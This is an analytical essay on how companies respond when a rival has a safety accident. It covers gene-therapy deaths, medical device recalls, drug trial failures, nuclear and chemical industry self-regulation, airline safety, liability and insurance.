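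People could tell which product was dangerous without knowing exactly why, which was much harder to work out. Juno's explanation in July was at best incomplete, and two more patients died after the company acted on it. Its later investigation found that the side effects were worse in patients whose new T cells multiplied very quickly. According to BioPharma Dive, intense chemotherapy, healthier T cells and variations in manufacturing could all contribute to this.

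In May 2017 Kite reported that a patient in its trial had also died of brain swelling, so the danger was not unique to Juno. The FDA still approved Kite's therapy five months later. One death among many patients who would otherwise have died of lymphoma was much less alarming than Juno's five among 38.

### Sarepta and the other Duchenne therapies, 2025–2026

Sarepta's case involved a product on sale as well as trials. Elevidys is a one-time gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease that mainly affects boys. It costs $3.2 million and is the only approved gene therapy for the disease. It uses an AAV to deliver the gene. Wilson, who had turned to AAVs because they seemed safer, warned in 2018 that high doses damaged the livers of animals.

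Two patients who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after receiving Sarepta's Elevidys. When Sarepta disclosed the second death in June 2025, its shares fell 42% in a day, while shares in Solid Biosciences, which was testing a competing therapy, rose. In July it emerged that a 51-year-old man had also died of liver failure in a Sarepta trial that used the same vector to treat a different muscle disease.

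On 18 July the FDA announced holds on Sarepta's trials for that group of diseases and asked the company to stop shipping Elevidys. Sarepta refused, then agreed three days later. The FDA also revoked the vector's platform technology designation, which Sarepta had announced the month before. The designation lets a company reuse data about a well-understood component when it applies for approval of other products that contain it. It assumes that evidence from one product applies to the others, and after three deaths the FDA had reason to think the danger might carry over too.

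The danger did not carry over to rivals in the same way. Elevidys and its two closest competitors all use AAVs, but not the same one, although BioSpace's *Sarepta Saga Has ‘Gone on Too Long’ as Competitors Catch Up* (2026) describes them as using the same vector. Regenxbio's therapy, RGX-202, uses a modified version of AAV8, according to PPMD's *REGENXBIO Initiates Pivotal Phase of AFFINITY DUCHENNE® Trial of RGX-202 Gene Therapy* (2024). Solid designed its own outer shell for the virus and says this shell sends more of the treatment to muscle and less to the liver.

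Elevidys sales have not recovered. They totaled $898.7 million in 2025, but only $241.9 million of that came in the second half of the year (Sarepta, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026 sales were $98.1 million, 70% below the quarterly average of about $328 million in the first half of 2025. Sarepta (2026) attributes the decline mainly to a new label that restricts Elevidys to patients who can still walk. By the time Sarepta appointed a new chief executive in July 2026, it had lost most of its market value over two years, as Fidler (2026) notes in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*.

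Solid and Regenxbio can't have gained any of those lost sales, since neither has an approved product, but they may benefit later. A patient can generally receive an AAV therapy only once, because the immune system then recognises the virus, so boys who hold off on Elevidys could still take a rival's therapy. At the list price, the drop in sales equals about 70 fewer treatments each quarter. Not all of these patients are potential customers for rivals, because many can no longer walk and Solid's latest trial, for example, only accepts those who can.

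### Where Regenxbio and Solid stand

Regenxbio is closer to approval. In June 2026 it finished treating patients in its confirmatory trial ahead of schedule, which the company credits to strong demand from patients and interest from researchers (Regenxbio, 2026). It planned to begin its FDA application in the third quarter, with safety data from 63 patients, and hoped for approval in the second half of 2027. The deaths among Sarepta's patients may have frightened some families away from gene therapy in general, but Regenxbio still filled its trial.

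Regenxbio's worst problems with the FDA concerned its own products. BioWorld reports that in January 2026 the agency put two of its therapies for rare childhood diseases on hold and in February rejected one of them, RGX-121, for Hunter syndrome. By June the FDA had changed its mind about the rejection. Gardner (2026), in *Regenxbio to resubmit gene therapy as FDA backtracks on another drug rejection*, describes the reversal as part of a wider effort to clear up rejections that seemed to contradict earlier agreements with companies. In August the FDA put RGX-121 on hold again after scans showed spinal abnormalities in five participants, none of whom had symptoms. In the filing that disclosed this hold, Regenxbio also reaffirmed its plan for the Duchenne therapy, according to secwatch.observer's *FDA clinical hold on REGENXBIO's RGX-121 for MPS II* (2026).

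Solid has moved more slowly with the FDA. PPMD (2026) reported in March that Solid had agreed with the agency on the design of its final-stage trial and planned to discuss a faster route to approval in the first half of the year. By August, Solid did not expect that meeting until late in the fourth quarter. Solid Biosciences (2026) reports that by that point it had treated 53 patients in its earlier trial and begun the final-stage trial in Australia and Canada. The company calls the therapy well tolerated, although Biotech Distilled (2026), an investor newsletter, reports a second serious side effect related to the treatment.

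The deaths of Sarepta's patients may have made officials more cautious about Solid, but Prasad's coming departure from the FDA is another likely explanation. BioCentury's *Solid eyes accelerated approval as DMD gene therapy faces FDA uncertainty* (2026) linked it to the doubts about Solid's route to accelerated approval. Investors were still willing to fund Solid's research. The company's cash and investments doubled from $187.9 million to $377.7 million in the first half of 2026, mainly because it sold $226.3 million of new shares and similar securities privately (Quartr's *Solid Biosciences (SLDB) Q2 2026 earnings summary*, 2026).

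The first day's trading was a poor guide to how Kite and Solid would progress. Kite's shares fell on the news of the deaths in Juno's trial, but Kite won approval 15 months later. Solid's shares rose on the news from Sarepta, but about 14 months later Solid was still waiting to discuss its route to approval.

### How much can a rival's own patients prove?

A rival can defend itself by pointing to patients it has treated safely. How convincing this is depends on how many there are and how often the failed therapy killed. Suppose the failed therapy killed a share *r* of its patients, and a rival has treated *n* patients. If the rival's therapy were equally dangerous, the chance that none of its patients would have died is

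(1 − *r*)^*n*.

Juno's therapy killed 5 of 38 patients, so *r* is about 0.13. If a rival's therapy were equally dangerous, the chance of no such deaths would be 49% among five patients, but only 6% among 20 and less than 0.1% among 50. Kite had treated dozens of patients by late 2016 without a fatal case of brain swelling, which was strong evidence that its therapy was safer than Juno's. The table applies the same calculation to all three cases. It assumes that rivals treat similar patients, which is only roughly true.

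| | Gelsinger, 1999 | Juno, 2016 | Sarepta, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of the technology | No approved gene therapy, few successes | No approved CAR-T therapy, but strong trial results | One approved gene therapy for Duchenne |
| Apparent cause | Immune reaction to a common type of vector | Something about one product | Liver damage from Sarepta's vector, possibly a wider risk of high AAV doses |
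| Time until a rival's approval | About 18 years | About 14 months | At least two years |
| Deaths among patients treated | 1 of 18 | 5 of 38 | 2 of more than 900 (Elevidys) |
| Chance that an equally dangerous rival sees no deaths in 50 patients | 6% | 0.09% | About 90% |

Deaths from Sarepta's Elevidys were so rare that an equally dangerous therapy would probably cause none in a trial the size of Solid's or Regenxbio's. The two companies' clean records therefore can't yet show that their therapies are safer, so they have to rely on differences in design. Some are reassuring, such as Solid's attempt to avoid the liver and Regenxbio's preventive treatment to suppress the immune system. But Regenxbio also says that it gives the highest dose of any gene-therapy programme, which may not be reassuring after deaths from liver failure.

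The calculation also helps explain why a rival's closeness to approval matters. A company about to apply has usually treated many more patients than one just starting, so officials can judge it by its own results. It also needs less new money before it can start selling. In 1999 hardly any gene therapy company had either advantage.

These three cases can't show which condition matters most, because the Gelsinger case had the least mature technology, the least reassuring evidence about rivals and the most distant approvals. The French leukaemia cases are a better test of how much the cause matters. They came only a few years after Gelsinger's death, when the technology was hardly more mature and approval was still far off. Yet the FDA's hold reached well beyond one institution, because researchers had traced the cancers to a feature that many other trials shared.

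## Do rivals speed up or slow down their own research?

Kite won approval 15 months after the deaths in Juno's trial, but this doesn't show whether the deaths sped up or slowed down Kite's research. Sales don't show this either, because a company sells what it has already developed. It can take over a competitor's customers while its engineers stop work on the next product to look for the same flaw. The new customers may even slow research down, if the company moves staff from development to production and support.

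In a race to be first with a technology, research speed matters more than sales. Suppose company A is 24 months from finishing a product and company B is 30 months away. An accident at A delays A by 12 months and B by 4. B now finishes first, after 34 months, and A finishes two months later. The accident has slowed B down but put it in the lead, and the technology arrives ten months later than it would have. If B had instead worked faster and saved 4 months, the technology would have arrived only two months late.

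### After a rival recalls a product

In 2005 Guidant, an American maker of implantable defibrillators (devices that correct dangerous heart rhythms), recalled several of its best-selling models after device failures and patient deaths. It did not submit another new defibrillator to the FDA for six years. Its main competitors, Medtronic and St. Jude Medical, submitted new ones in quick succession. *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response* (Ball, Macher and Stern, 2019) gives this example and tests whether it is typical.

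They used 13 years of FDA records, from 2003 to 2015. A company usually has to submit a new device to the FDA before selling it in the United States, so the number of days between submissions is a rough measure of how fast a company develops products. The records contain 16,456 submissions for devices similar to ones already on the market, which came 160 days apart on average, and 191 for novel and riskier devices, which came 641 days apart. For each submission, Ball and colleagues counted the recalls that the company and its competitors had made in the previous 24 months, leaving out minor ones such as labelling errors. Most of these recalls did not follow a death. The model is roughly

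log(days until the next submission) = constant + β₁ × log(own recalls) + β₂ × log(rivals' recalls) + other factors,

where the other factors include lasting differences between companies, products and years. A positive β means a longer wait.

A company's own recalls delayed its next submission, especially if they involved the same type of product. *Product Recalls and New Product Development*, a later version of the study that Stern presented, found that a single recall delayed the next submission by up to 43 days. Device makers tend to organise their staff by type of product, so the engineers who fix a recalled device are often the ones who would have been developing the next one.

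Rivals' recalls had the opposite effect, but it was small. For devices similar to existing ones, β₂ was −0.245. Ball and colleagues calculate that when rivals' recalls rose by one standard deviation, a company made its next submission 42 days sooner. One standard deviation is 422 recalls, more than the average of 345, so each additional recall brought the next submission forward by only about a tenth of a day.

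Even the 42-day estimate is probably too high. Ball and colleagues took the effect of a 1% increase in recalls and scaled it up to a 122% increase, but in a logarithmic model each further recall has less effect than the one before. An increase from 345 to 767 recalls multiplies the wait by (767/345)^−0.245, or 0.82, which makes the submission about 28 days earlier.

In the later version, only listed companies and companies with a broad range of products sped up. They made submissions more than two weeks earlier when rival recalls were one standard deviation higher. A company with many products has more staff to redirect, and a listed company may face more pressure from investors to exploit a competitor's trouble. The 2019 draft also reports that companies reacted most strongly in markets with few competitors, but gives no figures.

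For novel devices, an additional recall of a rival's product of the same type brought the next submission forward by 29 days. This effect is much larger, but it is estimated from only 191 submissions.

Companies submit a device to the FDA at the end of development, so a rival with a nearly finished device can submit it a few weeks earlier without speeding up its research. The study is therefore better evidence that rivals rush to market than that they do research faster.

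### After a rival's approach fails

Drug developers often stop their own trials when a rival's drug fails. In 2018 Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat, which blocks an enzyme called IDO, had failed in a trial. The drug didn't help patients enough, but it hadn't killed anyone. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug, citing epacadostat's failure. Bristol-Myers Squibb ended three trials of another IDO drug, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

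In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) looked for the same reaction in 10,639 drug projects between 1997 and 2014. Each project was one drug for one disease in phase II, typically the first serious test of whether a drug works. Krieger counted two projects as sharing a technology if their drugs acted on the same target in the body in the same way, and as sharing a market if they treated the same disease.

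The study uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. For the two quarters after a rival announced that it had abandoned a project, Krieger compared how often companies abandoned related projects with how often they abandoned projects of the same age, for the same disease, where no rival had recently announced a related failure. Rivals' failures came at different times, so a project could belong to the comparison group in one year and the affected group in the next.

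| What the failed project shared with the company's own | Change in the rate at which companies abandoned their project |
|---|---|
| Technology and disease | +109% |
| Technology only | +17% |
| Disease only | No significant change |

In an average quarter, companies abandoned 1.2% of projects. A 109% increase raises this to about 2.5%, so companies continued most projects even after the most relevant bad news.

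A company should continue a project if

*p* × *V* − *c*

is more than it could earn by doing something else, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of success and *c* is the remaining cost. A rival's failure can change both *p* and *V*. Suppose *p* is 30%, *V* is $400 million and *c* is $80 million, so the project is worth $40 million. If a rival with a different technology fails, there is less competition and *V* might rise to $500 million, which makes the project worth $70 million. If the rival used the same technology, *p* might also fall to 15%. The project is then worth −$5 million, and the company should stop even though the prize has grown.

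Krieger concludes that technological learning outweighs the benefit of having one fewer competitor. That benefit appeared in markets with few competitors, where companies became significantly less likely to give up after a rival using a different technology failed. In a crowded market, losing one of twenty competitors hardly changes *V*.

Similar drugs might also fail at about the same time because they share a flaw, without companies learning from each other. To check this, Krieger looked only at projects early in phase II, when most companies did not yet have their own results. The effect was about the same size, which makes that explanation unlikely.

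Companies paid less attention to rivals once they had better evidence of their own. Those with projects in phase III, the last stage before approval, did not react detectably to failures in phase II. In Krieger's model, *p* is a weighted average of the public estimate for the technology and the company's estimate from its own tests. Suppose a rival's failure lowers the public estimate by 20 percentage points. A company that gives the public estimate a weight of 80% lowers *p* by 16 points, while one that gives it a weight of 20% lowers *p* by 4. A failure should therefore slow beginners, who have less evidence of their own, more than companies close to finishing.

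Abandoning a project slows research on the failed approach, but it may speed up research on the alternatives. By Krieger's rough estimate, learning from rivals accounted for 129 terminations, about 5% of the total, and shifted more than $2 billion of research spending. If some of that money went to better projects, the companies may have reached a working drug sooner, but Krieger can't tell whether the terminations were wise.

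### Why device makers hurried and drug developers stopped

The two studies examine different kinds of failure, so their findings don't conflict. A recall usually concerns a fault in one company's version of a product that is known to work. After Guidant's recall, doctors still needed defibrillators and had no reason to think a safe one was impossible to make. In the formula, *V* rose for Medtronic and *p* hardly changed. When a trial of an unproven approach fails, *p* falls for everyone who uses that approach. Ball and colleagues make the same distinction, and add that high profit margins give device makers a strong reason to carry on.

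But rivals sometimes pull back even when the faulty product is already on sale. Krieger, Li and Thakor (2022) found in *Find and Replace* that after the FDA issued safety advisories about approved drugs, competing developers moved resources away from the affected area of medicine. The companies whose drugs were affected spent more on research, mainly by acquiring projects from others.

A warning about one drug can raise doubts about similar drugs, as happened after Vioxx, and it may also lead developers to expect stricter regulation. Whether rivals speed up or slow down probably depends on whether their own products could have the same fault, not on whether the product is on sale or still in trials.

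### When lawsuits frighten suppliers

Lawsuits against one company can slow its rivals even if the rivals' products are sound. Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* found that after lawsuits over a type of medical device, both the companies sued and other companies selling that type introduced fewer new products. A recall takes a competitor's product off the market, whereas a lawsuit can make a company fear that it will be sued next, which may explain why this finding seems to conflict with the study of recalls. Companies did not patent less, so they may have held back finished products more than they cut research.

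Research suffered when lawsuits reached the suppliers. In the 1980s a company called Vitek was the leading American producer of artificial jaw joints. Surgeons liked the implants at first, but found that they were breaking up and the surrounding bone was wasting away. The reports were of injuries, not deaths. Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, count 651 lawsuits against DuPont.

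Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company's total revenue from them was a few thousand dollars. DuPont won every implant case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Around the same time, patients sued suppliers of silicone over breast implants.

Makers of heart valves and pacemakers lost materials because of an artificial jaw joint they had nothing to do with. Many suppliers decided that implants weren't worth the risk. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

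Galasso and Luo measured the effect on research with American medical device patents applied for from 1985 to 1995. They divided these into 2,696 narrow categories and compared those consisting mostly of implants with the rest. They left out jaw and breast implants, so the failed products can't explain the result. After 1990, an average implant category had 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 expected from the trend in other devices, a fall of 36%. The gap in 1995 was about four times as large as in 1990, which fits a gradual withdrawal by suppliers.

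The shortage of materials is the most convincing explanation for at least part of the fall in patenting. Patenting fell significantly more among American companies than among foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials from suppliers outside the United States. Patients might also have become afraid of implants, or implant makers of being sued, but those fears would have affected foreign companies selling in the United States too.

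In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or producing the implant. Patenting began to recover gradually four to five years later, so the slowdown lasted more than a decade after Vitek's bankruptcy.

The suppliers could easily withdraw because implants brought them almost no revenue. In Galasso and Luo's model, a supplier can cover a moderate legal risk by charging more, but it stops selling once its expected loss on each unit exceeds what any customer would pay. A supplier that depended on implant makers for most of its business would have had a stronger reason to stay and share the risk, for example through insurance. Galasso and Luo suggest that suppliers could also withdraw from artificial intelligence and robotics, since many start-ups in those fields would go bankrupt after a large claim and leave injured people with only the supplier to sue.

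### When companies wait for each other's results

A company can also slow down before a rival fails, because it expects to learn from the rival's results. Suppose the company with the $40 million project could wait a year for the result of a rival's trial. The two drugs are so similar that there is an 80% chance that they succeed or fail together, and otherwise their results are independent. If the rival succeeds, the company's own chance of success rises from 30% to 86%, and its project is worth $264 million. If the rival fails, the chance drops to 6%, and the company skips its own trial and saves $80 million.

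The rival has a 30% chance of success, so waiting is worth 0.3 × $264 million, or about $79 million. Even if a year's delay reduces this by 10%, to $71 million, waiting is better than starting now, which is worth $40 million. But if the rival keeps its result secret, the company learns nothing by waiting, and the delay reduces the project's value to $36 million.

The example follows a model in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, who tested the idea using an American rule that took effect in 2017. The rule required companies to publish the results of more trials and publish them on time. Companies reported 60% of unsuccessful phase II trials within two years before the rule, and 75% afterwards.

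Research slowed after the rule. The median length of a phase II trial rose from about 700 days to about 900. The share of phase I trials that companies followed with another trial within a year fell from nearly 70% to less than 50%. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as rising costs. The pandemic probably also affected some of the later trials.

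The evidence on when companies started trials is more convincing. Companies were less likely to start a phase II trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported results, a pattern that appeared only from 2017. Rising costs alone would not make companies wait for those particular results.

Companies also reacted to the results as Krieger's study suggests they would. Each standard deviation increase in failures among drugs that worked in the same way made a company 1.17 percentage points less likely to start its own trial. The same increase among other drugs in the same therapeutic class made it 1.86 points more likely to start one. Krieger had found no average benefit from the failure of a drug that shared only a disease, but that study measured whether companies abandoned trials already under way. Companies may find it easier to respond to an opening in the market before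 they have spent money on a trial.

Waiting is much less attractive if the first company to succeed takes the whole market. In the example, waiting would then be worth nothing, because the company would have no market left if the rival succeeded, and its own chance of success would be too low to justify a trial if the rival failed. Krieger argues that drug developers normally have little reason to wait, because their patents run out while they wait. After an accident, a rival faces a similar choice if it expects investigators to publish the cause within a few months. It can wait for the report and perhaps avoid the same mistake, or carry on and try to get ahead.

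## Does a rival's accident make companies spend more on safety?

A rival that waits for the investigators' report may then spend money making its own product safer. Whether that spending is profitable depends partly on who would bear the cost if the rival had an accident itself. Spillovers between companies change who bears that cost, so they affect safety investment even in an industry that hasn't had an accident yet.

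### Who bears the cost of an accident?

Suppose an accident would cost the company responsible $100 million in lost sales, repairs and legal fees. A measure that lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point is then worth $1 million to the company, so the company won't pay more than that for it.

If contagion would cost rivals another $50 million, the industry would lose $150 million in total, and the measure is worth $1.5 million. But the company ignores its rivals' losses, so it turns down the measure at a cost of $1.2 million and spends too little on safety.

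If rivals would instead gain $40 million from customers who switch, that part of the company's loss is only a transfer from its shareholders to theirs. The industry loses $60 million, so the measure is worth $600,000. The company would still pay up to $1 million for it, so its private incentive to be safe is stronger than society's.

Harm to people outside the industry can reverse this. If the accident also does $70 million of harm to bystanders whom nobody compensates, society loses $130 million, and the company again spends too little. In symbols, let *L* be the company's own loss, *g* its rivals' combined gain (negative if they lose) and *h* the uncompensated harm to everyone else. Then

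cost to society = *L* − *g* + *h*.

The company considers only *L*, so it spends too little whenever *h* is greater than *g*. With contagion this is always true, because *g* is negative. With switching it depends on the size of *h*, the harm to outsiders, which could easily be the largest of the three amounts if the product can kill people who never bought it.

After the Tylenol poisonings, other drug companies together lost nearly four times as much market value as Tylenol's maker, Johnson & Johnson.

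Spillovers also affect whether companies help each other. A company has good reason to share what it knows about preventing accidents if a rival's accident would cost it $50 million, but a reason to keep quiet if the accident would bring it $40 million. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which was working for BP, killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011) quotes ExxonMobil's chief executive, who afterwards told an official inquiry that "safety is not proprietary". Companies can take that position more easily in an industry where one company's spill hurts them all.

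### Why companies share a reputation

Companies share a reputation when outsiders can see only part of what each one does. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole 1996) models this for individuals in a group, such as officials in a civil service, but much of the reasoning applies to companies in an industry. People judge an official partly on what they know about that official and partly on how the group has behaved. The group's reputation wouldn't matter if people could see every official's record perfectly, but no official would gain by protecting it if people could see no one's record.

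In an earlier version of the model, Tirole (1993) assumes that some people are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest weigh the gain from cheating against the trust they would lose. A single burst of cheating can then permanently damage trust in the group. People suspect newcomers however they behave, so newcomers gain little from honesty and cheat too, which justifies the suspicion. A short crackdown doesn't undo this. By analogy, a run of accidents could make people distrust an industry so much that a new company gets no credit for being careful and stops trying to be.

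When companies share a reputation, each is tempted to free-ride, relying on the others' care and spending less on its own safety. Suppose a safety measure costs one company $10 million and protects $30 million of the industry's profits. If the industry has two equal companies, each keeps $15 million of that benefit, so the measure pays for itself. If it has five, each keeps only $6 million, so none of them will adopt the measure on its own.

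But each company also has a reason to police the others. In the industry of five, the other four would gain $24 million between them if the fifth adopted the measure, so they should be willing to pay for it or press the company to adopt it. All five would be better off with an agreement that bound everyone. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that would help AI companies cooperate on safety, one of which is that they would share large losses if all of them were careless. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce, since each company would still save money by quietly breaking it.

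### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed nobody, but the oil spill commission says the reaction kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades. High construction costs probably also contributed.

According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), a panel set up by President Jimmy Carter recommended a new safety body. Nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which evaluates and grades plants. Every year, the operating companies' chief executives meet behind closed doors and see a ranking of the best and worst performers, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, says it also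 uses insurance rates to hold operators to account.

In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) describes how this system transformed safety at American nuclear plants. The title refers to the operators' belief that an accident at any plant would hurt them all. This is the best-known case of companies policing each other, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every operator belonged to it, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the federal regulator also demanded changes after the accident.

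The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) disputed how much safety had improved, arguing that certain "high priority" safety issues had remained open for nearly 20 years. The group mainly blamed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but if the group was right, peer pressure hadn't resolved those issues either.

### Chemical makers after Bhopal

The 1984 Bhopal gas leak killed thousands of people and was the worst of several events that damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

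In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to follow it. It had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but no targets that companies had to meet. A member needed a plan for reducing waste, for example, but could decide how much to reduce. Each company assessed its own progress, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

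King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They used official reports of toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 American plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of product. They classed a plant as dirty if it emitted more than predicted. They then compared how fast members and non-members improved, allowing for differences such as size and how well known the company was.

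Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler analysis they improved significantly more slowly. When King and Lenox also allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer significant, so they advise caution about concluding that the programme made members worse. Members also tended to be dirtier than other companies of their kind, so membership is a poor sign that a company is careful.

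Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members cut their emissions faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it, which would mean that it reduced pollution, though not in the way its founders intended.

The study measured routine emissions, not accidents, which are too rare to compare. Members may have become better at preventing a leak like Bhopal without polluting any less. They may also have reported their emissions more accurately than other companies, which would make them look dirtier by comparison.

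### Why did the nuclear scheme have more force?

The most important difference was probably that nuclear operators risked punishment if they ignored INPO. INPO twice gave its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The chemical association had no comparable threat. One of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law often limits the penalties that companies can impose on each other, so a trade association may need a regulator to impose them.

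INPO also had outside knowledge of each plant, while the chemical companies assessed their own work. There were fewer nuclear companies to monitor, too. American reactors stood on only 66 sites by the time of the oil spill commission's report, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. Regulation had reduced competition between the reactors' owners, so an operator that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to one that didn't.

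King and Lenox add that chemical companies were protecting their reputation, which they could do by changing public opinion instead of their plants' emissions. This may be a common weakness of such schemes. Jennifer Nash, who studied environmental codes, found that trade associations imposed them only in industries that the public and government distrusted. Most risk management at AI companies was also still voluntary in early 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

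The oil industry is a useful comparison because many of the same companies work under different national rules. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Britain then required every operator to show that it had a complete system for managing safety. In the United States, the industry's trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, fought a similar rule for years. The government adopted it only in September 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon explosion.

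Many companies drilling in the Gulf of Mexico already used such safety systems in the North Sea, so they knew how to run them. Yet between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones. Differences in the type of work could explain part of this, but the gap still suggests that another company's disaster improves safety mainly where it leads to enforceable rules.

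### Radiation scanners after the 2009 overdoses

Makers of medical scanners responded to accidents without a new law. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose during brain scans. The hospital had set up its computed tomography (CT) scanner wrongly. Investigators later identified about 385 affected patients at six hospitals, which used scanners from two makers, GE and Toshiba. No deaths appear in the accounts of the case. The FDA concluded that neither maker had broken the agency's rules.

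*Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patenting in eight categories for radiation safety, such as shielding and dose control, with 132 other categories for the same kinds of equipment. From 2010, the average safety category had 1.78 patents a year on top of the expected 1.63, an increase of about 110%. Some of that increase could reflect companies moving engineers away from other features, which would reduce patents in the comparison categories. Comparisons with more distant technologies gave smaller increases, between 36% and 87%.

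Companies also brought safer products to market. Applications to sell new radiation equipment rose by about 30% relative to other devices, mainly because of products whose descriptions mentioned the dose. Some improvements were simple, such as an alarm when the dose passed a set limit. Others required a different method of building the image, which the industry had shelved in the 1970s because it took 45 minutes to produce a single slice, compared with 30 seconds for the usual method. Faster computers made it practical, and it could cut the dose by up to 90%.

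Siemens and Philips, which had not made the scanners involved, also responded. The published version of *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* concludes that large and small companies increased their patenting to a similar degree, but large ones launched significantly more new products. The biggest makers' market shares rose between 2011 and 2013. An accident can therefore strengthen the market leaders, including the company whose product was involved.

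Companies probably invested this much because customers would pay for safer scanners. Doctors ordered about 20% fewer high-radiation scans than expected from the trend in other scans, but hospitals became about 25% more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine.

Conditions after the scanner accidents were unusually favourable for safety research. Hospitals employ specialists who can compare doses, and a maker can prove that its scanner uses less radiation. The accidents didn't lead to recalls that would have kept engineers busy with repairs. Scanners could also still be made much safer, which matters because in Galasso and Luo's model, fear of a product always shifts research towards safety but can reduce the total amount of research if existing products are already about as safe as science allows.

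### Why airlines seldom advertise safety

Airline passengers care about safety at least as much as hospitals do, but they can't measure it. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, sets out why this matters. Ignoring differences between routes, an airline's expected safety cost per flight is

cost of prevention + (chance of a crash × cost of a crash to the airline).

An airline should always spend on prevention until another dollar saves less than a dollar in crash costs. It will spend more than that only if passengers pay more for a safer flight. Statisticians can't tell the safety records of large American airlines apart, although in theory some airlines should offer exceptional safety at a high price and others less safety at a low one, because they would then compete less on price.

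Crashes are so rare that an airline's recent record is a poor guide to the safety of its next flight. Many also have unusual causes, so passengers are unsure whether to blame the airline or the weather. Savage adds that airlines consider it "unseemly" to claim fewer crashes than a competitor, and that such an advertisement could put people off flying altogether. An airline that wants to suggest it is safe may praise its experienced mechanics instead. It can more easily attract customers with legroom and timetables, which they can check for themselves.

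The penalty for a crash is also modest. Savage cites an American study covering 1960 to 1985, in which an airline lost the equivalent of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic. In Taiwan, the airline lost about 22% a month for two and a half months, and other airlines temporarily lost about 5%. The airline responsible would ignore its rivals' losses when deciding how much to spend on safety.

An airline can therefore save money by cutting maintenance while charging the same fares, and years may pass before it has a crash. The temptation is strongest for an airline close to bankruptcy, because it may go out of business before it has to pay for a crash. Minimum standards limit how much maintenance any airline can cut. Passengers also avoid a few airlines that are notorious for poor safety, even if they can't rank the rest.

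Aircraft makers have a stronger incentive because they sell to experts and need the public to trust flying in general. In the 1950s, only 20% of Americans were willing to fly, and there were 14 or 15 major airline accidents a year. By 1991 there were four or five a year, even though the number of flights had grown at least tenfold. The oil spill commission credits Boeing's close work with the regulator for some of this improvement, and notes that Boeing could not have expanded its business without it.

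### Liability

Courts can make a company pay for harm that it would otherwise ignore. In the example with $70 million of harm to bystanders, full compensation raises the company's own cost from $100 million to $170 million. Society's cost is $220 million with contagion and $130 million with switching. The company now counts the harm to bystanders, but it still ignores its rivals' $50 million loss under contagion and counts their $40 million gain under switching as a cost. Rivals generally can't sue for losses they suffer because an accident frightened their customers.

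Liability also stops adding to a company's incentive to prevent accidents once the harm exceeds what the company owns. A company with $500 million would lose the same amount in an accident that does $500 million of damage as in one that does $5 billion, because it can't pay more than it has. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. This matters most for the accidents that society most wants to prevent, and a start-up reaches the limit sooner than a large company.

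The evidence on whether liability encourages innovation is mixed. Galasso and Luo describe a study of large American manufacturers in the 1980s, which found that those with higher liability insurance costs tended to spend more on research. They also found that medical-device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. But suppliers' fear of lawsuits reduced innovation in implants. None of this work measured safety innovation directly, so more research may not have made products safer.

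A company that invests in safety because of liability may not choose the most useful measure. Galasso and Luo (2023), in *Managing Medical Device Liability Through Innovation*, point out that safety features differ in how much customers will pay for them and how well they protect the maker in court. A long warning may help a company win a lawsuit without preventing many injuries.

### Insurance

If the law requires a company to carry enough insurance, victims can receive more than the company owns. The insurer then has its own reason to prevent accidents. It can inspect the company, charge it more if it is careless, or refuse to cover it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) also gives examples of insurers that paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter rules.

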